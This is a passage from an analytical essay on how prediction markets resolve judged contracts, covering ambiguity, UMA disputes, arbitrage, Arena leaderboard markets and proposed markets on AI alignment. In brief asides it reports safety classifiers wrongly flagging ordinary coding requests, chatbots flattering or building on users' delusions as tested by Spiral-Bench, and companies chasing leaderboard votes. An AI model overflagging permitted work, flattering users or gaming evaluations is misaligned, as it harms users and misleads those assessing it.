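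Keynes was concerned with traders who predict later prices. He wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment that you think is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. Traders in prediction markets can also bet on later prices. Sethi describes a Polymarket trader who spent over $40,000 in January 2026, at an average of 15.6 cents a contract, betting that the United States would strike Iran that same day. The price rose as high as 55 cents, but there was no strike, and the contracts expired worthless. Sethi thinks the trader may well have known of a plan that was called off. But he also considers the possibility that the trader wanted others to suspect inside knowledge and copy the bets, while selling to them through another account.

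A contract limits this game because it ends. Unlike a share, which may never pay out a fixed sum, a Yes contract is worth $1 or nothing when it resolves, so a trader who is right about the ruling can ignore the price and wait. A long wait weakens this protection. Keynes noted that an investor who ignores short-term fluctuations needs greater resources and shouldn't operate on so large a scale with borrowed money. Resolution also doesn't correct for a bad judge, because it ties the price to the ruling.

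### Can traders price in the ambiguity?

In 2024, the argument resumed on LessWrong in a second post, *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*. It was prompted by a Polymarket contract on Venezuela's presidential election, whose rules did not make clear what should happen if the official result was not credible. One commenter did not see a serious problem, arguing that most contracts resolve neatly and that if 5% or so end in dispute, traders can allow for it with a wider spread, the gap between the prices at which one can buy and sell. Someone with positions in 10,000 markets might see 500 resolve in surprising ways, but would be on the winning side about as often as the losing side, so the errors would mostly cancel.

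The reply described an imaginary share with a 95% chance of tracking Google's stock price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's head. The share would have a market price, but if it fell by 10%, an observer could not tell whether Google was in trouble or Pichai was losing hair. The first commenter answered that share prices often move for reasons that have little to do with the company, as they did early in the COVID pandemic, and that people could easily check which kind of news was responsible.

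A variant of the price formula helps to decide between them. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the facts and the criteria leave the answer open, and *r* the chance that the judge says Yes in those cases. If the judge is right in all other cases, the price is (1 − *a*)*q* + *ar*. With *a* = 0.05, *r* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.7, the price is 69 cents, which is close enough to 70 for most purposes. Even if traders' estimate of *r* went from 0 to 1, the price would rise by only 5 cents. For a contract like this, the commenter who would price the ambiguity in is right.

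With *a* = 0.9, the formula becomes 0.1*q* + 0.9*r*, which depends mostly on *r*. This is the case for both the lenient and the strict judge, because the truth about the models changes their rulings only a tenth of the time. Contracts on alignment probably have a higher *a* than the average contract. One participant in the exchange guessed that a third of AI-related questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than ten points. The critics also argued that ambiguity is concentrated in controversial cases, where a trustworthy source would be most valuable. If so, a hospital that wants to compare A and B would have little reason to be reassured by a low average level of ambiguity across thousands of contracts on sports and elections.

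The claim that errors cancel assumes that they are independent. Suppose a trader holds 500 disputed Yes contracts and a coin flip settles each one. She will collect about $250, and chance will usually change this by no more than $11 or so. If one judge settles all 500 and is strict about doubtful cases, she may collect nothing. A systematic error like this is harmless if traders and readers know its direction and size, because traders will pay less for Yes and readers can correct for the error when they interpret the price. If they don't know, the 500 contracts amount to one large bet on how strict the judge is.

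Someone who reads the price of a single contract can't average out the judge's errors across many contracts. Using more judges can help if their errors are independent. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of three judges will be right 78% of the time, and that of nine will be right 90% of the time. But if all nine mistake politeness for honesty, they will make the same errors, and adding a tenth will not help.

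Ambiguity also weakens arbitrage, in which traders profit from price differences between markets and so help keep prices accurate. Suppose Yes costs 70 cents on one platform and 80 cents on another. A trader can buy Yes on the first and No for 20 cents on the second, but she is sure to get $1 for her 90 cents only if both platforms resolve the same way.

*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that platforms differ substantially in how they specify and resolve events, and that there is no machine-verifiable test for whether two contracts cover the same event. If the platforms disagree, either both of her contracts pay or neither does. If those two outcomes are equally likely, her average profit is still 10 cents, though she could lose all 90. If the cheaper platform is always the stricter one, neither contract pays when they disagree,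 and a 10% chance of disagreement reduces her average profit to zero. She can also lose money when a platform voids a doubtful contract. If the cheaper platform refunds her 70 cents and the other resolves Yes, she loses the 20 cents she spent on No.

### When there is no fact to find

The discussion so far has assumed that the claim is either true or false. It may be neither for models A and B, whose scores the imaginary laboratory published, because their order depends on how much weight each score gets. In that case *s*, *f* and *q* are undefined, because their definitions require a claim that is true or false, and no correction can recover the truth from the price. The price is then only a forecast of which weights the judge will choose.

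News about the models can still move that price. If traders considered every combination of weights equally likely and A's honesty score rose from 0.90 to 0.95, the price would rise from 55 to 62.5 cents. The rise would reflect a real improvement in A, but 62.5 cents would still not be the probability that A is more aligned, because no such probability would exist.

Hanson (1990) saw the same limit when he first proposed betting on disputed scientific claims, in *Could Gambling Save Science*. He imagined that Alfred Wegener could have opened a market on his theory of continental drift, which most geologists rejected in his lifetime. An official body of geologists would have judged it a century later. Hanson expected that, with enough study, one answer to most scientific questions would eventually stand out to almost anyone who considered them carefully, but he thought this might not happen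 for questions about the morality of abortion or the nature of God. The question of how much honesty should count against harm avoidance seems closer to the morality of abortion than to continental drift.

### The case for forecasting a judge

A defender of judged markets can accept all of this and still argue that a good judge's verdict is worth forecasting for its own sake. The hospital cannot spend six months studying A and B, but it might very much want to know what a panel of doctors, engineers and ethicists would conclude if they did, even if the panel had to choose weights that the facts don't determine. People ask doctors and lawyers for their considered opinions for the same reason.

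A judge with some discretion can follow the purpose of a question when its wording fails. A commenter on the 2022 LessWrong post warned that tighter criteria are more likely to depart from the question people wanted answered, as happened when a Kalshi contract on student debt relief depended on the legal form of the relief. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* likewise describes an apparent trade-off between making a question unambiguous and making it match what the asker wants to know.

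There is some evidence that people can forecast a careful judge's conclusions. *Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports an experiment with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of European industrialisation. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured it more than continental Europe's did, a claim about as hard to settle as whether an AI system is "more aligned". Forecasters predicted how credible she would find each claim after about 45 minutes of research, and the organisers paid them according to how much they improved on the group's combined forecast. She then spent six hours researching eight of the ten, chosen at random. Nobody knew in advance which eight, so the forecasters had a reason to work on all ten.

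The combined forecasts of one group, drawn mostly from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments, did roughly as well as giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own estimates, made after three minutes per claim, did about as badly as giving 5% to such an event. The forecasts of a second group, recruited through an online work platform, did about as badly as hers, but these people did not know who the judge would be and put in less effort.

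The organisers also hid the forecasters' predictions from the judge, Van Nostrand, until she had ruled, so that she would not follow them. She did see the forecasters' sources and arguments before ruling, so some of their success may still have come from supplying her with evidence. When she saw the predictions afterwards, she changed none of her verdicts. Each forecast cost about 20% more than asking her directly. Forecasting would save money only if forecasters covered many more claims than she could check, or if their costs fell.

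Random selection would let a market on alignment use an expensive judge. A foundation could open contracts on a hundred pairs of models, have a panel study five randomly chosen pairs for months, and void the contracts on the other ninety-five. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* argues that the judge need not know more than the forecasters do, because the judge's role can be to keep their forecasts reasonably well calibrated.

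Hanson's *How To Fund Prestige Science* applies the idea to scientific papers. Traders would bet on how historians will rank a paper about 30 years later, if it is among those chosen for study. Several groups of historians would work independently, and their median would become the official rank. Later historians would evaluate the earlier ones, with money and reputation at stake, so each generation would have a reason to judge carefully. A hospital can't wait 30 years, and AI models are replaced much sooner, but a second panel could recheck some of the first panel's verdicts after a year of experience with the models.

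The organisers of the Van Nostrand experiment acknowledge that all of this depends on trust in the judge. When Van Nostrand spent another three hours on each of two claims and reconsidered the rest a week later, her verdicts were highly consistent. This is good evidence that forecasters had a stable view to predict, but a judge can be consistently wrong, and forecasters who share her blind spots will score well by repeating her mistakes. The hospital could reasonably pay for a forecast of what a trusted panel would conclude about how the two models treat patients, but not for a forecast of the panel's view on B's hidden aims, because the panel would have seen no evidence about them.

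## What disputed markets show

Van Nostrand spent six hours on eight claims, while the judges on the large platforms rule on thousands of contracts a month. People have traded more than $100 million on some of those contracts. Polymarket's disputes are the best documented, and they give some idea of how a contract on models A and B would fare.

### From a proposal to a vote

Suppose Polymarket had listed that contract and 31 December has passed. Someone proposes that it resolve Yes and posts the usual $750 bond. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can do this, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that a vote at UMA in August 2025 restricted proposals to approved addresses. The first list had 37 addresses, including those of employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA. By December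 2025, UMA required proposers to have made at least five Polymarket proposals in the previous six months, with accuracy above 95%.

Anyone can still dispute the proposal within the two-hour window by posting a bond of the same size. The first dispute leads to a new proposal. After a second dispute, people argue the case on UMA's Discord server for a day or two, and then UMA's token holders vote. Polymarket estimates that a disputed resolution takes four to six days in total.

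Holders must lock up, or stake, their tokens to vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the stake. According to UMA's *FAQs*, voters have 24 hours to submit a scrambled vote and another 24 hours to reveal it, so they cannot copy each other. An answer wins if 65% of all staked tokens back it. Until May 2025, a simple majority was enough. If no answer reaches the threshold, the question goes to another round. According to *DVM 2.0*, UMA's description of the voting system, a result also needs votes from at least 5 million tokens, and voters can delete a question after four failed rounds.

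The penalty for voting on the losing side is much smaller than Astral Codex Ten's account of confiscated currency suggests. Voters who lose or miss the vote forfeit 0.1% of their stake, which the winners share. Suppose 70% of the stake backs Yes, 20% backs No and 10% doesn't vote. If a No voter and a Yes voter each have 10,000 tokens staked, the No voter loses 10 and the Yes voter gains about 4. This gives voters a mild reason to side with the majority, but a voter who had also bet on the contract could easily have more to gain or lose from the bet.

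UMA treats whichever answer reaches the threshold as correct. Its voter guide advises against voting based on the market odds, but suggests looking at them and considering extra research before going against strong odds. This is sensible advice for a football match, because the bettors have probably seen the score. For models A and B, the odds would largely reflect guesses about the vote. Voters who double-check only the answers that contradict the price will tend to agree with it.

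These steps were still in place in late November 2026, but Polymarket and UMA have been changing the software behind them. In July, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited a new link between UMA and the second version of Polymarket's contracts. Proposals and disputes work as before, but administrators get more control over bonds, challenge periods and who may propose. According to the audit, Polymarket's administrator or arbitrator can also settle a market directly. On Polymarket's separate American site, its own staff resolve markets, according to PolymarketGuide.

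### How often traders dispute a result

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, retrieved records of 140,582 Polymarket events in October 2025. Users had disputed 558 of them, or about 0.4%, and trading on those 558 totaled $972 million. By the paper's figures, a single contract on Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes accounted for more than a fifth of that trading.

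Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 1.5% of proposals. It counts proposals made to UMA, which also serves insurance schemes and transfers between blockchains, while Wen and colleagues divide by all contracts on Polymarket, including those still open with no proposal to dispute. UMA claims that 98% of more than 55,000 questions went undisputed, a figure repeated by Asianet Newsable. That implies a dispute rate of about 2%, close to Kota's figure. Polymarket prefers to cite the share of contracts that reach a vote, which is only 0.2% according to ReadOn's *Strange Judges* (2026). That share is lower partly because many disputes end with the second proposal. These differences explain why some figures are higher than others, but the sources don't give enough detail to convert one into another.

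The number of disputes has grown. Market Briefs, a newsletter, counts 230 contracts that went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. That was under 1% of Polymarket's contracts, according to Coinlive's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's reporting, but disputes were more common in larger markets. The Defiant (2026) reports more than 1,150 disputed markets so far in 2026, more than in all of 2025. Some of this increase presumably reflects Polymarket's growth.

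A market can be disputed even when its contract is clear. UMA explains that many disputes arise because someone proposed a result too early, for example by naming the winner of the Super Bowl five minutes before the game ended. The proposal is wrong even if that team goes on to win. Premature proposals may explain why sports, where a final score needs little interpretation, made up the largest share of the disputes Wen and colleagues found, at 31.5%, ahead of politics at 20.4%. One aim of the 2025 whitelist was to reduce such proposals.

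An unclear contract can also go undisputed. A successful disputer receives half of the proposer's bond, or $375, and an unsuccessful one loses $750. Someone who hasn't bet on the contract should therefore dispute a result only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. If a ruling on A and B looked like a coin toss, an outsider would lose $187.50 on average by disputing it. A trader who held No contracts would have reason to dispute it only if a No would pay her more than $375. Large markets have such traders, but a small market on alignment might not, and doubtful rulings could then go undisputed.

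### Agreement with the ruling

Wen and colleagues also tested whether language models would settle disputed contracts the same way as UMA. They gave five models web search and the official rules for each of the 259 disputed contracts that had since resolved. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final resolution in 232 cases, or 89.58%. The worst, a version of GPT-4o built for search, matched it in 71.43%.

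The paper treats UMA's resolution as the ground truth and concludes that the models are reliable evaluators. But DeepSeek and UMA could both have been wrong in the 232 cases where they agreed, and the study gives no independent way to tell which of them was wrong in the 27 where they disagreed. If they made errors independently and equally often, 89.58% agreement would imply that each was right about 94.5% of the time. That assumption is doubtful because the models and UMA's voters rely on much the same news reports. If both took a reporter's loose use of a word at face value, they would agree on the wrong answer.

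Some of the cases were probably easy, because a dispute over a premature proposal leaves little to interpret once the match is over. The paper's example of a typical record is "proposed", "disputed", "proposed", "resolved". Under Polymarket's rules, a contract with that history settles on the second proposal without a vote by token holders, so in such cases the models matched a proposal that nobody had challenged. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 259 contracts resolved No, which makes it hard to know how well a program that always answered No would have done.

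The second experiment tested whether models could predict disputes from a contract's rules and dates alone. The test set contained 549 disputed contracts and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and two of the four models did worse than guessing.

Claude flagged 34% of the disputed contracts and about 20% of the others. Only 0.4% of all Polymarket contracts end in dispute, so at these rates about one in 150 of the contracts it flagged there would be disputed. It would be of little use for screening new contracts.

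Wen and colleagues infer that the clarity of the rules is not decisive and that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation. That is plausible for their sample. But if many of the disputes were about premature proposals, no one could have predicted them from the wording, and the result is little evidence about contracts whose central term is unclear. The models' failure is also weak evidence that a better reader could not have predicted the disputes. In two of the best-known disputes, the difficulty is easy to find in the rules, at least in hindsight.

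### Four contested rulings

In one market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Wen and colleagues put the trading at over $200 million and The Defiant at $237 million. Astral Codex Ten says traders bet over $100 million on whether he would wear one in any given month. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others objected that he had no tie and the pieces didn't match.

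An earlier ruling had held that a jacket he wore to the Pope's funeral was not a suit, and most news organisations had declined to call it one. Over the following months, reporters began using the word. UMA's voters were supposed to respect both their own precedent and the media consensus, which now conflicted. The voters switched sides several times before settling on No. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one.

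More evidence would not have helped, because everyone had seen the photographs. Precedent did not help either. In 2024, a LessWrong commenter had proposed that platforms publish a note after each unclear case and use the notes to settle later ones. This works as long as people keep using the word in the same way. Researchers' use of "aligned" could easily change over the life of a contract, and a judge would then face the same choice between an old ruling and current usage. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar dispute in June 2026, over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace.

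The contract on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election was disputed because it named two sources for the result. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* quotes Polymarket's rules, which made official information from Venezuela the primary source but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". The government announced that Nicolás Maduro had won, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that he had lost. During the dispute, the price of a Maduro win moved between 84 and 57 cents. According to the post, one fall, to 63 cents, probably followed a US government statement that his opponent had won. That statement could influence the judges, even though it was not an official Venezuelan source and didn't change how anyone had voted.

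Polymarket's contract on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election resolved in favour of the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, after people had bet $6.15 million on it. Manifold's question relied only on the national electoral council, so Maduro was the winner under its wording. Metaculus, whose question mentioned the council "or other credible sources", also resolved to Maduro. The author thought Maduro was the better reading of Polymarket's rules too, although he didn't believe Maduro had really won. If Manifold had used real money, a trader who bet on Maduro on Polymarket and against him on Manifold would have lost money on both bets.

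A Polymarket contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela was also disputed in 2026. It defined an invasion as a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion" of the country. On 3 January, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured Maduro, and the US government announced that it would "run the country", a claim it later walked back. The contract resolved No because the Americans did not seem to be trying to hold territory.

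Many people would call this an invasion, and the traders who had bet on Yes were unhappy. The definition had replaced a vague word with a question about intentions, which outsiders had to infer from actions and from a statement that the government withdrew. If a contract defined the more aligned model as the one with better aims, its judge would similarly have to infer those aims, with even less evidence.

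The fourth dispute arose from a revised number, not a vague word. Kalshi ran a contract on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, to be settled when a major news source published the number. *The New York Times* published a figure minutes after the ceremony, without saying that it was preliminary, and reported a higher one the next day. Kalshi decided that the first article had met the criteria and that the correction did not affect the outcome. Traders who had predicted the correct audience therefore lost to those who had predicted the first figure. Contracts that rely on a published score for an AI model need a rule for revisions, because whoever publishes the score may change it later.

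The judges in these cases followed different principles. On the election, UMA's voters disregarded the primary source and paid out on what most observers believed had happened. The ruling on the invasion followed the written definition rather than ordinary usage, and Kalshi applied its rules as written even after learning that the figure was wrong. Each decision can be defended, but traders in a contract on A and B could not be sure which approach the judge would take.

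### The same claim at two prices

Equivalent contracts can also trade at different prices on different platforms long before they resolve. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched contracts from ten platforms, covering more than 100,000 events between 2018 and 2025. About 6% of the events were listed on more than one platform at the same time. Prices of equivalent contracts differed by 2 to 4% on average, even in busy markets and after allowing for trading costs.

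Gebele and Matthes attribute the gaps to structural frictions rather than different beliefs about the event. A trader who buys Yes on the cheaper platform and No on the other cannot offset the two positions and take her profit at once, because neither platform accepts the other's contracts. She has to leave her money in both until the contracts resolve. If that takes a year, a gap of 3 cents earns her about 3%, which is less than she could expect from the stock market. If it takes a month, the trade is much more attractive, and the wait alone is less likely to explain a gap of that size.

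The same gap could appear if traders fear that the two platforms will rule differently. Gebele and Matthes exclude this possibility in their model by assuming that each contract resolves according to its stated rules, but the Venezuelan election shows that this doesn't always happen. The measured gaps are therefore good evidence that prices fail to converge, but weaker evidence that traders aren't worried about how judges will rule.

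Even simple facts can have more than one resolution source. Kalshi's contract on the highest temperature in New York uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures, so the contracts can have different prices without anybody making a mistake. Two platforms that compared models A and B would have many more ways to differ, because each would choose its own tests, weights and judges. A hospital that saw a price of 55 cents on one platform and 70 on the other could not tell whether the traders disagreed about the models or were betting on different things.

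### Whether alignment contracts would do as well

Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks disputes are a minor problem. His impression is that the platforms have handled them as well as possible. He attributes almost all the famous cases to honest ambiguity in the rules. The one exception on his list is a 2025 vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. He complains about lurid coverage of insider trading and manipulation, and argues that what matters is "the base rates, the consequences, and the alternatives". By his estimate, Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi close to five thousand, so it is no surprise that a few go wrong.

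This is a persuasive defence of the platforms' record. Most Polymarket contracts settle without a dispute. Courts and sports referees also make contested decisions, and people still rely on them. UMA's voters did not choose the words "suit" and "invade", and any other judge would have had to interpret them too.

The low rate is much less informative about contracts on alignment, because the platforms mostly list questions they expect to settle cleanly. Suppose 99% of contracts are like this and traders dispute 0.2% of them, while the remaining 1% depend on unclear terms and traders dispute 20% of those. The overall rate would be about 0.4%, which is what Wen and colleagues found, but it could also be 0.4% if traders disputed both kinds equally often. Distinguishing these cases would require sorting contracts by how much interpretation they need, before knowing which ones ended in dispute.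 Wen and colleagues use categories such as sports and politics, which don't separate contracts this way.

Contracts that resolve cleanly are the ones people need least. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* points out that other institutions have usually already reached a consensus on the answer. It raises the question of how current markets would have handled the 2000 American election, when George W. Bush and Al Gore disputed the result.

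The platforms that accept the most questions about AI would be a better guide than Polymarket's average. But no one seems to have published counts of how many questions Metaculus annuls, or of how often traders contest question creators' rulings on Manifold. The closest available evidence is the LessWrong commenter's guess in 2024 that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% of those on Manifold were significantly ambiguous. This is not a dispute rate, because a question can be unclear for a year and still resolve without argument if events stay well away from the doubtful cases.

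The commenter noted that most questions about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, don't specify whether a model may search the web or make several attempts and give its most common answer, either of which can change the score. He thought it would be quite easy to halve the share of ambiguous questions but hard to get it down to 5%. He was writing about tests of capability, where a question's author can remove much of the doubt by adding a sentence about the test conditions.

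## What existing markets on AI models price

People already bet millions of dollars a month on comparisons between AI models, mostly on which one is best. Polymarket and Kalshi settle these contracts with a public ranking. This leaves the judge very little to interpret, but it also means that "best" is limited to what the ranking measures.

### How a leaderboard picks the "best AI model"

Both platforms rely mainly on Arena, a site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena converts the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, it should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them. A lead of 100 points means 64% of the votes, and a lead of 4 points means 50.6%.

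The rules for markets on AI models have become exact. Polymarket's 2026 contract *Best AI model on August 31?*, for example, pays on whichever model ranks highest in Arena's overall text table at noon Eastern time, with "style control" off. Models that Arena marks "AutoEval" are not eligible, and any model not listed when the market opened counts as "Other".

Style control is Arena's statistical adjustment for voters' tendency to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type. Arena estimates how much these features help a model and removes their effect from its score. The adjustment is on by default, but the contracts with the most trading use the table without it, so a trader who bets on the name at the top of the default leaderboard may be reading the wrong table. Kalshi's contract for the end of 2026 also uses the table without the adjustment. The instructions in Solflare's copy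 of that contract, *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, are to tick "Remove Style Control" when checking the source.

Kalshi's contracts also depend on how Arena ranks models whose scores are close. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for contracts on individual models, uses "Rank (UB)" at 10 a.m. Eastern time. This rank is one plus the number of models that are ahead by more than the statistical uncertainty. Suppose the top two models, A and B, score 1,500 and 1,496, each give or take 6 points. The ranges overlap, so both models rank first. Kalshi breaks the tie by score, so A's contract pays $1 and B's pays nothing, even though voters would choose A over B only 50.6% of the time.

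A contract can therefore trade near $1 even if the leading model is only slightly better. If everyone expected A to keep its 4-point lead until the deadline, A's contract would trade at almost $1. If a contract on alignment had this design, a hospital that saw A trading at 90 cents could not tell whether A was much more aligned than B or only slightly more aligned but likely to stay ahead.

No way of resolving an exact tie is obviously right, and the platforms have tried several. The Manifold question *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* quotes Kalshi's rule for 2024 and is set to follow Kalshi's result for 2025 except in a tie.

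| Contract | What happens in a tie |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, end of 2024 | The tied companies resolve No |
| Manifold's question for 2025 | Two tied companies resolve at 50% each |
| Kalshi, end of 2026 | Higher score wins, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Polymarket, August 2025 | First company in alphabetical order wins |
| Polymarket, August 2026 | Higher unrounded score wins, then first model name in alphabetical order |

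Polymarket's 2025 rules broke ties alphabetically, giving the example that Google would beat xAI. Its contracts on individual models apply the same rule to different versions of one model. According to the copy of *Best AI model on April 17?* on the trading site Accrue, "claude-opus-4-6" would have beaten "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" in a tie.

The August 2026 contract had a similar pair of leaders. With $23,063 traded, "claude-opus-5-high" stood at 53 cents and "claude-opus-5-max" at 45. Both names refer to the same model, at different levels of effort. Traders were almost certain that Claude Opus 5 would come first, and the price gap reflected their guesses about which setting would score higher. Someone who saw only the 53-cent price would have thought the leading model was much less certain to win.

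### One title and two possible winners

Polymarket has also run contracts with style control on, so two different models can count as "best" on the same date. The most likely example is 31 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 early that month, and CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the model's most capable version had taken first place on the leaderboard. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* records $7.5 million of trading on the month-end contract, which had style control off. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* reports that this contract resolved to Google.

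The style control setting would explain this, but so would two more weeks of votes. There seems to be no record of both tables on the same day, so a split between them is likely but not proven. There was no split a month later, when Google won the 30 September contracts both with style control on, as Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* shows, and with it off.

The two contracts had nearly the same title, except that one said "top" model and the other "best". Neither word shows which contract used the adjusted table. A trader who expected OpenAI to do well only in that table would have needed to know, as would anyone quoting the price.

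### What the volume measures

The amounts are large for such a narrow question. The January 2026 contract, with style control off, attracted $29.0 million, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, and the February contract attracted $22.5 million.

Much of this money was on companies with almost no chance. In January, $7.5 million of the trading was on Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that also develops AI models. For October 2025, Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* shows $1.1 million of trading on Microsoft and only $417,000 on Google, which won.

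One probable reason is that traders buy No on companies with almost no chance of winning to earn a small, nearly certain return. Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the top AI model on September 30?* lists leading traders in a contract that resolved No, and most of them had bought No at between 97.6 and 99.8 cents. At 99.8 cents, $10,000 of trading earns about $20 and gives readers no new information. Volume is therefore a poor guide to how much thought has gone into a price. If a contract on alignment had millions of dollars in trading, it would be worth checking which outcomes the money was on.

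### Release dates, coding tests and safeguards

On 13 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having October's best model, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. Under the market's resolution criteria, these were each company's chances of leading one table of user votes at noon on 31 October. 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, followed the market's title instead and presented the prices to Taiwanese readers as the market's judgement of each company's strength in developing AI.

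Results can be very different on another test. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a Kalshi market on which company will lead LiveBench's coding table at the end of 2026. LiveBench is a set of tests with regularly rewritten questions. In late August, Anthropic's contract traded near 60 cents. The median forecasts from a panel of eight experts were 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI.

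The panel reasoned mostly about releases. Anthropic led by 85.99 points to 83.94, but seven of the eight experts thought a new OpenAI model under its Codex brand for programmers was the most likely thing to change the race. A company can lose such a contract without its models getting worse, because a rival releases a stronger one in December. The same would be true of a contract on which company has the most aligned model, but not of one that named the two models to be compared.

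Some contracts depend even more on timing. Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays if a company holds first place alone on at least one day before a set date. If A's developer led for 364 days of the year and B's for one, the contracts on both companies would pay.

The LiveBench contracts also don't cover every possible winner. Kalshi listed nine companies, and if any other company comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing. The panel gave this a 9.5% chance, so by its estimate the nine fair prices would add up to 90.5 cents. One unlisted company, Abacus.AI, already had a model in fifth place.

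Safety measures can also lower the price of a company's contract in these markets. Anthropic had suspended its leading model, Claude Fable 5, because of American export controls and brought it back on 1 July with new safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged some ordinary coding and debugging requests, and according to 商傳媒, some experts believed that the score of 85.99 already reflected these errors. If they were right, a trader who learned in June that Anthropic was adding safeguards would have had a reason to sell its contract. In that case, a high price in a capability market is not evidence of safety and could occasionally be weak evidence against it.

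Developers also have a financial reason to care about these leaderboards. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from paid evaluations by June 2026. A company can try to win votes instead of building a better model.

### Markets closer to alignment

No contract with substantial trading seems to be directly about which model or company is the most aligned or the safest. The closest are small questions on Manifold, and their resolution criteria are much narrower than their subject.

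One market is on what the top Safety Score on Spiral-Bench will be at the start of 2027. Spiral-Bench tests how a chatbot responds to a simulated user who is easily led into delusions. A model scores well if it pushes back or suggests getting help, and badly if it flatters the user or builds on the delusion. The score is relevant to the second sense of alignment, the user's own interests, but it covers only one kind of conversation and may not measure alignment more generally. The contract's payout depends on the highest score any model achieves, regardless of whether that model is A or B, so it cannot help the hospital choose between them. Almost nobody had traded on it when last checked, so its price was little more than the opinion of a few people.

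Manifold also has questions on whether Anthropic will announce that a model has reached a given AI Safety Level. These levels describe how strict the safeguards around a model need to be, given what the model could help someone do. Despite the name, a higher level means the model has more dangerous capabilities, and it doesn't directly measure the model's aims.

These contracts also depend on an announcement, which is easy to verify but is the company's decision. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its level 3 safeguards as a precaution. It said it had not established whether the model's capabilities required them, but could no longer rule this out.

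The price formula for judged markets applies here, with Anthropic as the judge. Let *q* be the chance that a new model has the capabilities that define a level. Suppose the company always announces the level if the model has them (*s* = 1) and, out of caution, announces it 60% of the time if the model does not (*f* = 0.6). If *q* is 20%, the contract should trade at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68 cents. A reader who took that price as the chance that the model was that dangerous would estimate 68% instead of 20%. The contract would trade lower for a less cautious company with equally dangerous models.

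### Yudkowsky's market on a good outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, opened the most ambitious market in this area on Manifold. Traders bet on what the reason will be if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can) has an "okay" outcome. The market doesn't use a leaderboard. It had 593 traders by February 2026 and closes in 2200.

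An outcome counts as okay if it achieves at least 20% of the attainable value and the people alive at the time do not meet an awful fate. The 20% threshold is imprecise because nobody knows how much value is attainable. Suppose that in 2200 ten billion people live long and happy lives on Earth. This might be most of the attainable value if the alternative was a slightly happier Earth, or a tiny fraction of it if humanity could have settled other galaxies. Tetlock's clairvoyant could describe that world in every detail and still be unable to say whether it counts as okay.

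The possible answers also overlap. One is that alignment turns out to be easier than Yudkowsky expects, and another is that getting AI systems to do the alignment research works. Both could be true, and the second could cause the first. If traders were certain of both, the prices might be 50 and 50, or 90 and 10, depending on which answer they expected Yudkowsky to choose. A low price therefore doesn't mean that traders think an answer is false. The Arena contracts avoid this problem because their tie-breaks always leave one winner.

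Some traders doubt that the market will ever resolve, and a second Manifold market takes bets on whether Yudkowsky's will be voided. In principle, the chance of voiding does not distort the prices. A trader who pays 55 cents for an answer gets her money back if the market is voided, so she only needs to consider the cases in which it isn't. But the chance of voiding weakens her incentive to research the question. If she believes the answer will be worth 70 cents if the market resolves, her expected gain is 15 cents when voiding is impossible and 1.5 cents when it has a 90% chance.

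### Money locked up until 2200

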